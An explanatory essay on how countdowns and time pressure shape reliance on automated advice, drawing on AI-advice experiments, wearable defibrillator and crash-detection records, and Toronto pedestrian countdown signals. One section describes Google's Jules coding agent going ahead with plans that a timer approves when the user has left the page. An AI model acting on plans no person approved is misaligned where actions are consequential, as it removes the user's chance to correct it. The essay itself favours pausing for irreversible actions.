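In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and its own set of logical rules linking symptoms to medicines, so people could work out the answer themselves. The best medicine scored one point, a second-best medicine, which treated fewer symptoms, scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason for each recommendation.

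One group saw the advice before answering. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. A third group got a random mix of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice, and a fourth group never got any.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in alternate blocks. One timer counted down the time left in the block. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers, but nothing else happened when the time ran out. Swaroop and colleagues use "time pressure" to mean the presence of these timers, since the blocks were equally long with and without them.

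When the advice came first, people took 39 seconds per alien with the timers and 48 without, and their average score hardly changed (0.72 with the timers and 0.74 without). They agreed with 56% of the wrong or second-best recommendations with the timers and 51% without, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The experiment probably understates the timers' effect, because people who had worked with the timers kept working faster after the timers disappeared.

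Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked through a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none. These are the averages, with a rough total score calculated from them:

| Advice | Timers | Time per alien | Score per alien | Agreement with wrong or second-best advice | Approximate total score in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
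| None | No | 86 s | 0.66 | – | 9 |
| None | Yes | 44 s | 0.51 | – | 14 |
| Before answering | No | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% | 12 |
| Before answering | Yes | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% | 22 |
| After answering | No | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% | 12 |
| After answering | Yes | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% | 17 |

This time, the timers clearly increased overreliance when the advice came first (*p* = 0.008). When it came second, the increase was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. With timers on the screen, people who saw the advice first were also faster than those who saw it second (*p* = 0.02), and their average scores were similar. Without timers, the order of advice did not significantly affect speed, score or overreliance.

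The timers seem to have lowered scores most among people with no advice. Their average score fell by 0.15, about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, though Swaroop and colleagues don't report a test of this drop. The drops of 0.03 among people with advice could easily be due to chance.

These results are some of the best evidence that showing the time can change decisions even when the limit stays the same. They also fit the prediction that a countdown makes people rush, since people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds when the recommended time was 60. But people with the 60-second timer could see how fast they were expected to work, while the others had to guess. A plain countdown of the 20 minutes might have had less effect.

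Rushing may have been reasonable, because the instructions asked people to treat aliens correctly and to treat as many as possible, and people with timers earned more points in total. But somebody who copied every recommendation in ten seconds would score highest, with about 84 points, while giving 24 aliens the wrong medicine. Whether the extra speed is worth those errors depends on what happens to aliens who go untreated.

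The overreliance figures also include cases where people accepted a second-best medicine, which would have worked. Accepting one of those to save time is a much smaller mistake than accepting a wrong one.

### Differences between people

Some people consistently followed the AI much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided people into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half. A person's half in the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, with or without timers. In the first experiment, behaviour in an opening block with timers also predicted later overreliance, but behaviour in an opening block without timers did not (*p* = 0.64). How somebody works without a timer may therefore be a poor guide to how they will work with one, although the test without timers involved only 41 people.

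Only the less overreliant half scored higher than both the people without advice and the AI by itself. This comparison is partly circular, because following bad advice lowers the score. But the pattern largely held when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten.

The best time to show advice also seemed to depend on how much people overrelied on it. Among people who received mixed advice with timers, the more overreliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came second. The other half did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. A system could therefore ask overreliant people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The finding is exploratory and comes from only about 46 people across both halves. Personality questionnaires did not significantly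 predict who would overrely, so a system would have to identify these people by observing their behavior.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

The puzzles were new to everyone who tried them, whereas experts may have habits that protect them from bad advice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen, which gave 560 judgements with advice.

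Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown bar that shrank and changed from mint to reddish pink. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test took that long on average. After 7.5 seconds, the image and the AI's advice blurred. People could still answer after the bar ran out.

The researchers measured reliance with an index. If *I* is a person's estimate alone, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the person's final estimate, the index is

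|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

The score is 0 if the person repeats their earlier estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. Someone who estimated 40% alone, saw the AI's estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5.

The same experiment is the subject of a longer analysis by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The two papers give these comparisons, of which only some come with a statistical test:

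| Measure | No countdown | Countdown | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance index | 0.49 | 0.55 | Significant (one-tailed *p* = 0.005) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.63 | None |
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 | Significant (one-tailed *p* = 0.045) |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.74 | 12.23 | Not significant |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 | None |
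| Average error in those 19 judgements, in percentage points | 19.42 | 27.79 | None |

The rise in the index is the best-supported result. It was still significant in the 2026 analysis, which excluded cases where all three estimates were identical and used a stricter two-tailed test (0.48 to 0.54, *p* = 0.017). The rise in errors without AI is less certain, since a two-tailed test would give *p* = 0.09. The AI appears to have reduced the countdown's effect on accuracy, but this reduction was far from significant (*p* = 0.46).

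The countdown did not increase the number of correct judgements that bad advice overturned. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. Rosbach and colleagues argue that the countdown made these errors more severe. The errors were more severe on average, but with 19 cases in each group, the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could well be due to chance.

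Even the index can be above zero when the AI has had no influence. Suppose a pathologist working alone estimates 40%. Two weeks later, the pathologist ignores the AI's estimate of 60% and says 35%, only because estimates vary from day to day. The index is then 5/30, or 0.17. If the second estimate is hurried and comes out at 30% instead, the index rises to 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably noisier, so some of the rise from 0.49 to 0.55 may be noise rather than reliance.

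The 2026 paper uses a statistical model to predict the final estimate from the person's earlier estimate and the AI's, but this only partly solves the problem. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the person's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A noisier earlier estimate would shift the weights in the same direction, because it is a less reliable measure of what the person thinks. The paper doesn't test whether the weights with the countdown differ from those without it.

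The 2024 paper was mainly about confirmation bias, here the tendency to follow wrong advice more readily when it resembles one's own mistake. The researchers expected time pressure to increase this bias, but the coefficient they used to measure it fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that hurried people follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them. Both coefficients differed significantly from zero, but the researchers did not test whether the drop was significant.

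The countdown came with a blurred image, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the shrinking bar. After seven and a half seconds, people had to answer from memory. That alone could have moved their answers towards the AI's single number, which is easier to remember than a field of cells.

### Pressure before and after the advice

Earlier studies of automated aids disagree on how time pressure affects reliance. The 2026 pathology paper reports that Rice, Hughes and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of how programmers use AI tools, also cites a 2009 paper by Rice and others for the view that time pressure increases reliance.

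The order of events may explain part of the disagreement. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer spatial puzzles and estimate counts, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They separately varied the time people had to give their first answer and to reconsider it. The effect of the first limit depended on the task, but people with less time to reconsider were less likely to follow the AI.

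*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite when the advice came first. After some training, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction already on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to create an error that people had learned enough to notice. People rejected 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The true gain from the extra 15 seconds could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

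These findings fit together if hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have. People who see the AI's advice first start with its answer and need time to find a reason to reject it, while people who have already committed to their own answer need time to be persuaded to change it. The pathologists' results fit this explanation too, because they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and had the AI's estimate in front of them.

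The alien experiment fits this pattern less well, since overreliance rose slightly with timers even when the advice came second. But participants were hurried in both phases, with a recommended 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 for the revision, so they may have had little confidence in their first answers.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for emergency medicine, cites results from Swaroop and colleagues as suggesting that advice should come first when time is short, because people who saw it first were faster and about as accurate. This is reasonable if the goal is average accuracy, but riskier if the AI's rare errors are the dangerous ones, because those people also accepted more of its bad recommendations.

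### When following the advice makes sense

A person who cannot tell whether the advice is right should follow whichever is more reliable, the AI or their own judgement. A time limit makes their judgement less reliable but doesn't affect the AI's. In the second alien experiment, the AI scored 0.70 on average. People without advice scored 0.66 without timers and 0.51 with them, so the AI's lead grew from 0.04 to 0.19. It is therefore unsurprising that people relied on the AI more when they had a timer.

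People who follow an AI more often accept more of its good advice and more of its bad advice. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a hurried person in 70. Somebody who copies the AI every time accepts all ten of its errors, the worst possible score for overreliance, but still gets 20 more cases right than somebody who ignores it. A rise in overreliance therefore does not by itself show that people are deciding badly, so experiments also have to report how often people follow correct advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, likewise observe that the pathologists' greater reliance could help when the AI is accurate and do harm when it errs.

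Most people have a third option, which is to check the advice. Let *a* be the probability that the advice is right, *q* the probability that a check exposes and corrects bad advice, and *r* the probability that it makes the person wrongly reject good advice. Checking improves accuracy if

(1 − *a*)*q* > *ar*.

Checking an AI's advice can reduce errors when people have plenty of time but add errors when they are rushed. In an invented example, an AI is right 90% of the time. With plenty of time, a person checking it might catch half of its errors and overturn 2% of its correct advice, preventing 5 errors per 100 cases and causing about 2. In a hurry, the same person might catch only a fifth of the errors and overturn 5% of the correct advice, preventing 2 errors and causing about 4.5.

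Following the AI is a fault when the person had time for a useful check and didn't make it. It can also be a fault when some errors do more harm than others, a difference that average accuracy doesn't measure. For example, if a pathologist wrongly judges that a sample has enough tumour cells for a genetic test, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment, whereas the opposite mistake usually does less harm.

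Time limits are most awkward when an organisation employs someone to catch the AI's mistakes. A reviewer with too little time to check the AI's advice can do no better than copy it, and the pair is then exactly as accurate as the AI alone. The time limit has made the review useless, so it is a mistake to blame the reviewer for overreliance.

### More time for doubtful cases

When an organisation cannot give every case more time, Rastogi and colleagues propose using the AI's confidence to choose which cases get it. People would get the shortest acceptable time on cases where the AI is confident, and the time saved would go to the others. If the AI is unsure about 30% of cases, giving people 25 seconds on those and 10 seconds on the rest takes an average of 14.5 seconds per case.

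A rough calculation suggests that extra time is more useful on doubtful cases. Suppose the AI is wrong on 40% of doubtful cases and 5% of confident ones, and 15 more seconds raise the share of errors that people catch by 19 percentage points, as with the planted errors. People would then catch nearly eight more errors per 100 doubtful cases, but only about one more per 100 confident ones. The real gain would be smaller, because the researchers had chosen errors that people could spot, and more time helps only people who know something the AI doesn't. On the other cases, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, yet people disagreed with it only about 10% of the time however long they had.

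Rastogi and colleagues prove that their policy is the best one under certain assumptions, including that more time never improves accuracy on cases where the AI is confident. That assumption could hold if extra time leads people to reject good advice, but it would fail for an AI that is often confidently wrong. The researchers therefore recommend a minimum time for every case.

Their second experiment gave modest support. Overall accuracy was about the same however the time was divided. But the policy helped people reject wrong predictions when the AI had little confidence in them, at least if people could also see that confidence. Seeing it may explain much of this benefit, since people who know the AI is unsure have a reason to doubt it whatever the time limit.

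Taking longer doesn't necessarily make people more independent of AI advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) studied the importance of a decision rather than its time limit. People facing higher stakes deliberated longer but deferred more often to an AI that was wrong, although the increase in deference was only a trend. People may take longer over cases that confuse them, and confusion is also a reason to defer.

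### A limit on each case or on the whole batch

A time limit on a batch and a limit on each case can have quite different effects, even when they allow the same total time. Suppose a reviewer has ten cases, and nine need five seconds each while one needs 35. A limit of 100 seconds for the batch leaves 20 seconds to spare. A limit of ten seconds per case also totals 100 seconds, but it cuts off the hard case after less than a third of the time it needs. If the cases that are hard for people are also the ones the AI gets wrong, the reviewer will be short of time on the cases that most need checking.

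A time limit on a whole batch lets people divide their time as they choose, but they may spend too long on the early cases and have to rush the last ones. A countdown for the batch could help them keep pace. Swaroop and colleagues expected people to feel relaxed at the start of a block and rushed at its end, so they added the 60-second timer to spread the pressure evenly.

Some experiments limit the time for a whole task and others limit the time for each decision, and both kinds of limit vary widely. The programmers in *Offloading Score* had either one hour or four hours to build a web application, and could use any AI tools and divide the time as they liked. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, allowed either 15 seconds or four seconds for each decision. In four seconds, a person may only just have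 time to read the advice, and so mainly has to decide whether to trust it. Somebody with an hour can also decide which parts of the work to give to the AI and which parts of its output to test.

As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists' deadlines normally come from the number of specimens they have to get through, not from a countdown on each slide, so the ten-second experiment may not show how they behave at work. The experiment more closely resembles a veto window, except that the pathologists had to enter a number even to agree with the AI. Agreeing in a veto window takes no action, so overreliance could well be higher there than in any of these experiments.

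## Records of products that act when a countdown ends

Some products in everyday use already have veto windows. A wearable defibrillator shocks its wearer, and a phone calls the emergency services, unless somebody cancels the countdown. Records from such products can cover thousands of people over months of ordinary life. Because the person may be unconscious, the designer has to make the device act when nobody responds, so a conscious person who misses the warning gets an unnecessary shock or emergency call.

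### A shock unless the wearer presses the buttons

A wearable defibrillator is a vest for people at temporarily high risk of sudden cardiac death, often in the weeks after a heart attack. Skin electrodes monitor the heartbeat, and the vest gives an electric shock if it detects ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation. In tachycardia, the heart's lower chambers beat dangerously fast, though some people stay conscious. In fibrillation, the chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, so the person soon collapses. Movement or poor skin contact can produce signals that resemble either rhythm.

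*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes the warnings given by the LifeVest, made by the US company ZOLL. The vest takes five or six seconds to recognise a suspicious rhythm and another ten to confirm it. It then vibrates, sounds a siren and plays a spoken warning to bystanders. The vest delivers a shock no sooner than 30 seconds after recognition.

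To prevent the shock, the wearer has to hold down two buttons at the same time. If the wearer lets go, the warnings continue. Holding the buttons therefore shows that the wearer is still conscious, because someone who faints will release them.

The length of the window depends on the heart rhythm. ZOLL's *LifeVest Clinician Brochure* gives default response times of 60 seconds for tachycardia and 25 seconds for fibrillation. The shorter time for fibrillation makes sense because the person cannot object and delay is dangerous. Recorded times vary more widely. In *Prevention of Early Sudden Cardiac Death after Myocardial Infarction*, Rohrer, Manninger and colleagues (2023) studied 105 Austrian wearers, whose vests gave nine shocks between 29 and 110 seconds after the abnormal rhythm began. *Therapy optimization in patients with heart failure* lists times of 46 to 69 seconds for five other patients.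 The escalating alerts act as a rough countdown, like the steps of a staged takeover request.

### How often the vest shocks somebody unnecessarily

*Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports VEST, a randomised trial that assigned 1,524 people to wear a defibrillator vest after a heart attack. The trial recorded 57,451 alarms, about one for every 31 hours of wear. The median alarm lasted seven seconds. Nine people received at least one unnecessary shock, and 20 received at least one they needed.

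Several studies have since counted unnecessary shocks in ordinary medical practice. The largest, *Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy* (Duncker, Marijon and colleagues, 2025), followed 19,598 wearers in Germany. ZOLL funded the study and supplied the data, though at least two experts independently classified each shock. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* covers 781 wearers in a European registry, and *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) reviews 134 patients at a Berlin hospital.

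| Study | Wearers | Recorded alarms | Wearers who got an unnecessary shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olgin and colleagues | 1,524 | 57,451 | 9 (0.6%) |
| Duncker and colleagues | 19,598 | – | 105 (0.5%) |
| *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* | 781 | – | 2 (0.3%) |
| Kovacs and colleagues | 456 | 10,653 | 0 |
| Dang and colleagues | 134 | 3,019 (false alarms only) | 0 |
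| Rohrer and colleagues | 105 | 2,788 | 0 |

The groups of 134 and 456 people had no unnecessary shocks, but this is weak evidence that those wearers were better at stopping shocks. At the German rate, the smaller group would have none about half the time, and the larger about 9% of the time.

Because few wearers need a shock, even an error rate of 0.5% can make a large share of shocks unnecessary. More than a quarter of the shocks from the German vests were unnecessary (150 of 545). In VEST, nine of the 29 people who received a shock did not need it.

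Without the buttons, the ratio of unnecessary to necessary shocks could be far higher. In the Swiss registry that Kovacs and colleagues studied, only 111 of the 2,996 recordings that lasted at least 30 seconds showed tachycardia or fibrillation. Wearers held off the shock in most of these episodes, and 17 ended in a shock. If just 1% of the nearly 2,900 false recordings had also ended in a shock, unnecessary shocks would have outnumbered necessary ones.

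In Berlin, wearers ended 61% of the false alarms by pressing a button, and the other 39% stopped by themselves. Some of the alarms that wearers ended would presumably have stopped anyway, so not every button press prevented a shock.

### Missed warnings and mistaken vetoes

The VEST figures do not explain why nine people failed to prevent an unnecessary shock. Among about 1,900 other wearers who were conscious when they received an unnecessary shock, nearly half had not used the buttons and about a fifth had used them improperly. Improper use might include pressing only one button or letting go too soon. These figures cover only people who were shocked unnecessarily, so they don't show how often wearers in general miss a warning.

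Some of these shocks happened while people were riding motorcycles, lawnmowers or tractors. The shaking can produce a false signal and may also mask the vibration alert, while the engine drowns out the siren and the rider needs both hands to steer. Slightly more time to respond would help little if the rider noticed nothing until the engine stopped.

The buttons can also fail. In a recall notice for the LifeVest, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warns that the response button could work intermittently, which might prevent a conscious patient from delaying a shock. In a log of button presses, a failed press could look the same as no attempt.

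Distinct alarm sounds can make a mistake less likely. ZOLL's *LifeVest 5100 Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) Quick Guide* (2022) tells wearers to press the buttons when they hear a siren and to read the display when they hear a gong. A wearer who remembers the difference can respond to a siren without using part of the response time to read the display.

Wearers can also make the opposite mistake and hold off a shock they need. In VEST, 69 people held off shocks. Three of them received appropriate shocks within a few minutes but died, though the trial cannot show whether an earlier shock would have saved them.

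Holding off a shock during a real arrhythmia can be correct, because the vest is meant to spare people who are still conscious. In the European registry, 22 people used the buttons in 47 episodes, about half of which were sustained ventricular tachycardia. But a conscious person may collapse a few minutes later, so the buttons can only hold off the shock temporarily, and the vest has to keep monitoring the heart and be ready to restart the warnings.

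Frequent false alarms could also lead people to stop wearing the vest. Nearly one in ten wearers in the VEST trial had more than 100 alarms in 90 days. A patient in the Berlin study stopped wearing the vest because of frequent false alarms and then had a sudden cardiac death.

One death does not establish a general pattern, and Kovacs and colleagues found that people wore the vest for nearly 21 hours a day whether they had many alarms or few. This comparison could still hide some harm, because wearing the vest longer allows more time for false alarms. Dang and colleagues found more false alarms among people with longer daily wear. If the alarms also led some people to take the vest off, the two effects could cancel out.

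### Emergency calls after a suspected crash

Some iPhones and Apple Watches can detect a severe car crash and call the emergency services. According to Apple, the device first sounds an alarm and shows an alert for ten seconds, while the person can call for help or dismiss the alert. If the person does neither, a 30-second countdown begins. During the countdown, the device makes loud whooping sounds, the phone vibrates and flashes its lights, and the watch taps the wrist hard. When the countdown ends, the device makes the call and plays a recorded message with its approximate location.

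The whole window lasts 40 seconds. An earlier version of Apple's instructions described a second stage of ten seconds, which made the whole window 20 seconds.

The sensors can mistake other violent movements for a crash. PhoneArena's *Don't hang up on emergency services if your iPhone automatically calls them* reports that skiing and roller coasters have set off false alerts, sometimes without the user noticing. An alert on a phone inside a ski jacket is easy to miss, and a person with both a phone and a watch has to check the watch, because the slider for making the call appears only there.

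Apple also changed its advice on false calls and now tells people to stay on the line until a responder answers, then explain that they do not need help. If they hang up, the responder presumably cannot tell a skier who is fine from a driver who has lost consciousness. A person who misses the countdown can therefore still correct a false call by speaking to the responder, but cannot undo a shock.

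A longer countdown gives people more time to cancel a false call, but it delays help for those who cannot respond. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 50 false alerts for every crash in which the person is unresponsive. If people fail to cancel 30% of false alerts with a 20-second countdown and 20% with a 40-second countdown, the longer countdown prevents five unnecessary calls for each real call it delays by 20 seconds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how busy the responders are, since time spent on a false call could delay help for somebody else.

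The trade-off also depends on what people do after a false alert. Apple lets users turn crash detection off, and a skier who does so to avoid embarrassment may forget to turn it back on before driving home. A longer countdown could therefore protect some drivers by making false calls less annoying, even though it delays real calls.

### Coding plans that a timer approves

Software users may leave a request unanswered because they are doing something else. Jules is a Google AI agent that writes and changes computer code. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that Jules produces a plan before writing any code, and the user can read it, ask for changes and click to approve it. If the user navigates away, however, a timer eventually approves the plan. The instructions don't give the timer's length.

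Once the user leaves, the approval step works as management by exception, although it looks like management by consent. When the timer ends, the product therefore goes ahead without a decision from the users who are least likely to be watching. A user who had moved to another page would not see a countdown even if the approval page showed one.

Google's *FAQ* also says that people can submit a task, do something else and return when it is finished. Each task runs in a fresh virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software, with its own copy of the user's code. A bad plan should therefore mostly waste time, as long as somebody reviews the changes before using them.

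Under these conditions, it seems reasonable for the agent to proceed. If it paused instead, a developer who submitted a task at six in the evening could return at nine the next morning to find no work done. If the request expired, the developer would have to start again. But pausing would be the better default for an agent that sends payments or deletes records, because losing a night usually does less harm than an action nobody can undo.

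Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that reviews and refines Jules's auto-approved plans, which people may never read, before Jules runs any code. Google reports that this reduced the task failure rate by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%.

The figure includes no comparison with plans that people reviewed, so it does not show that automated review can replace a person's approval. It may also miss an important kind of error, in which an agent completes a task successfully but does something the user did not intend, such as removing an old feature that customers still need. The user might notice this in the plan even if a second agent with the same instructions did not.

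Usage logs could show how many plans people open before the timer approves them and how often they later discard the results. But comparing the plans people approve with those the timer approves would be misleading, because people probably stay to read the plan when a task is difficult or important. The plans they approve could therefore fail more often even if their reviews are useful.

### Comparisons that product records lack

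Product records are most useful for studying rare errors. If a longer window cut the share of wearers who get an unnecessary shock from 0.5% to 0.25%, an experiment would need about 9,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The German study had enough people for two such groups, but it observed ordinary care rather than assigning wearers to different windows.

The LifeVest's default response time is 25 or 60 seconds, depending on the heart rhythm it detects, so comparing missed warnings at the two times would not isolate the effect of the time allowed. A person in fibrillation cannot press the buttons however long the window is. Even among false alarms, the movements that look like fibrillation may differ from those that look like tachycardia, and some may make the alerts harder to notice.

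Comparing a product before and after a change is also difficult. Apple could count false calls with the shorter and longer countdowns, but calls from ski areas would fall every spring anyway, and a software update might improve crash detection at the same time. The analysis would need to compare the same season in different years and separate the effect of the countdown from the effects of other changes.

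ZOLL says that it added a machine-learning step to the LifeVest in 2018 to reduce false detections, and that most wearers now have no false alarms in 90 days. VEST enrolled participants between 2008 and 2017, so its alarm counts come from an older version of the vest.

The versions differed less in unnecessary shocks. By a rough calculation, about five people per million hours of wear received unnecessary shocks in VEST, compared with about four in the German study, which began in December 2021. With only nine cases in VEST, that difference could easily be due to chance.

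The records also cannot isolate the effect of showing or announcing the time left. Every LifeVest wearer gets the escalating alerts, and every unanswered crash alert leads to the same countdown. Removing the warnings would not be a fair test, because people cannot object to a shock or a call they don't know is coming.

A countdown would be safer to test on an approval timer for code, since a bad plan in a virtual machine does little harm. Google could randomly assign users to timers of different lengths, and separately randomize who sees the time left. Users who leave the page could get a notification with or without the time left. Traffic engineers can make a similar comparison by adding a countdown to a signal without changing how long its lights last.

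## Field studies of traffic signals that count down

Many pedestrian signals show how many seconds are left to finish crossing. Cities have added this countdown to existing signals at thousands of crossings, and the lights still change on the controller's schedule. People take real risks at these crossings, and the police record the collisions.

A driver approaching the crossing can often read the countdown meant for pedestrians and work out when the traffic light will turn yellow.

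### Toronto's staggered installation

Toronto began installing pedestrian countdowns in November 2006. Before then, a flashing hand warned pedestrians that the light for the traffic beside them would soon turn yellow. The countdown added the number of seconds left but did not change how long the hand flashed. Kapoor and Magesan (2012), in *Paging Inspector Sands*, used police records of collisions at 1,794 intersections from 2004 to 2008 to find out what difference the number made. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2014.)

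The city was replacing its lamps with energy-saving LEDs and added the countdowns at the same time to save money. Cost also decided the order of the work, which started in a few central areas and spread outwards. In most months, some intersections therefore had countdowns and others did not, for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous they were. For each intersection and month, Kapoor and Magesan estimated

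collisions = usual level at that intersection + citywide level in that month + *β* × (1 with a countdown, 0 without) + chance variation,

where *β* is the effect of the countdown.

After allowing for a citywide decline in collisions, from 5,058 in 2004 to 4,194 in 2008, Kapoor and Magesan found that the countdown raised monthly collisions per intersection by 0.012, or about 5% of the earlier average of 0.229. When they compared each intersection only with its own past, they instead estimated a fall of 0.022 a month.

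Multiplying their estimates by 1,794 gives the monthly change across the city, and the standard errors give a 95% range:

| Type of event | Change per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All collisions | +22 | 0 to +43 |
| Collisions between drivers | +21 | +3 to +39 |
| Rear-end collisions | +19 | +8 to +31 |
| Collisions at an angle | +1 | −7 to +8 |
| Pedestrians struck | −6 | −11 to 0 |
| Minor injuries | −5 | −10 to +1 |

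The rows overlap. Rear-end collisions account for nearly all of the increase. Kapoor and Magesan found no detectable change in deaths, major injuries, or the number of people and cars using the intersections.

The increase in rear-end collisions is the best supported of these results, and the overall increase is less certain. Of the 1,794 intersections, 819 had no collisions in five years. A standard statistical model for counts leaves those intersections out, and Kapoor and Magesan report in an online appendix that its estimate was no larger than its standard error. They calculated a 17.5% increase by dividing that estimate by the average for all the intersections. The intersections left in the model had nearly twice as many collisions on average, so the increase should be about 10%. Kapoor and Magesan attribute the lack of significance to the excluded data, which is reasonable, but the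 exact figure of 5% for the overall increase is not very reliable.

The result for pedestrians is harder to believe. The estimated reduction of six people struck each month is nearly a quarter of the 2004–2006 average, yet the yearly total barely changed, from 301 in 2006 to 296 in 2007 and 295 in 2008. The estimate can be right only if the total would otherwise have risen.

The LED lamps are a further complication, because they arrived with the countdowns and the comparison can't separate the two.

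### Why cars might run into each other

Suppose a driver is 60 metres from the stop line and the countdown shows four seconds. At 50 km/h, the car will arrive just after the light turns yellow. At 60 km/h, it will arrive with 0.4 seconds to spare. A driver who can see the number has a reason to accelerate, and if the driver in front decides to stop instead, the two may collide. Kapoor and Magesan think this is what happened in Toronto.

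Kapoor and Magesan considered two other explanations for the increase in collisions. Pedestrians might have behaved more recklessly and forced drivers to swerve or brake, but then one would expect more pedestrians to be struck, and fewer were. Drivers might also have watched the countdown instead of the car in front. Kapoor and Magesan argue that this distraction should fade as drivers get used to the display, whereas the increase grew. In their most detailed analysis, the increase was small and mostly not significant for the first six months, but from the tenth month onwards it was 0.045 collisions a month, about 20% of the earlier average.

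This is fairly good evidence against distraction, though only the intersections that got countdowns early could show a long-run effect, and those were mostly in central areas. If the effect does grow over time, the 5% average is probably too low, because some of the comparison intersections already had countdowns and were also getting worse.

The police records give less direct support than they seem to. Collisions in which a driver was following too closely rose by about 13 a month, but those in which a driver was speeding did not change. Drivers may still have accelerated, because they can do so without breaking the speed limit, and officers who arrive afterwards may not be able to tell how fast a car was going. But officers often attribute rear-end collisions to following too closely whatever the cause, so the rise in collisions attributed to tailgating may mostly duplicate the rise in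 rear-end collisions.

Kapoor and Magesan also give a theoretical reason why a public countdown could cause collisions. Two drivers approach from different directions, and each either gives way or pushes on. Let *π* be the gain from pushing on when the other driver gives way, *c* the cost of a collision, and *p* the probability of a collision if both push on. When neither driver can do better by pushing on more or less often, the probability of a collision is

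(1/*p*) × (*π* / (*c* + *π*))².

The gain *π* is larger when more time is left, because the driver is less likely to be fined for running a red light. In an invented example, *c* = 10, *p* = 0.5, and *π* is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Drivers who know the time left never collide when *π* is 0 and collide 5.6% of the time when it is 2, an average of 2.8%. Drivers who don't know the time left act on the average *π* of 1 and collide 1.7% of the time. The informed drivers collide more, even though they push on slightly less often overall (17% of the time instead of 18%), because they see the same countdown and push on at the same moments.

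This argument about information that everybody shares doesn't fit the Toronto data well. The model describes cars that meet from different directions, but in Toronto rear-end collisions increased and collisions at an angle hardly changed.

### Telling only the pedestrians

The paper takes its title from a code that British theatres are believed to use. If there is a fire, the manager pages "Inspector Sands" so that the ushers can deal with it before the audience panics. In KUNC's *Safety Feature for Pedestrians Has Undesired Consequence* (2014), Magesan makes the same point about a bomb in a building. Kapoor and Magesan similarly suggest announcing the time left in the countdown through a speaker that only pedestrians can hear.

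The idea follows from their results if pedestrians gain from the countdown and drivers misuse it. But deaf pedestrians would lose the information, and others could struggle to hear it on a busy street. A display that people can read only from the crossing might work better. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement against an ordinary countdown, so the benefit is a prediction.

It is also unclear whether the visible countdown did more harm than good. By the estimates above, Toronto had about four extra rear-end collisions for each minor injury it avoided. Many people would accept four collisions that only damaged cars to prevent one injury, although some of those collisions will have hurt people too.

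### Other analyses and other cities

Two groups of health researchers studied the same installations in Toronto. Escott, Richmond and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of pedestrian countdown signals on single and two vehicle motor vehicle collisions*, analysed 94,175 collisions at or near 1,965 intersections and found that the collision rate rose by 7.5% (95% range 4.2% to 10.9%). This agrees with Kapoor and Magesan's finding about cars, although both results come from the same signals.

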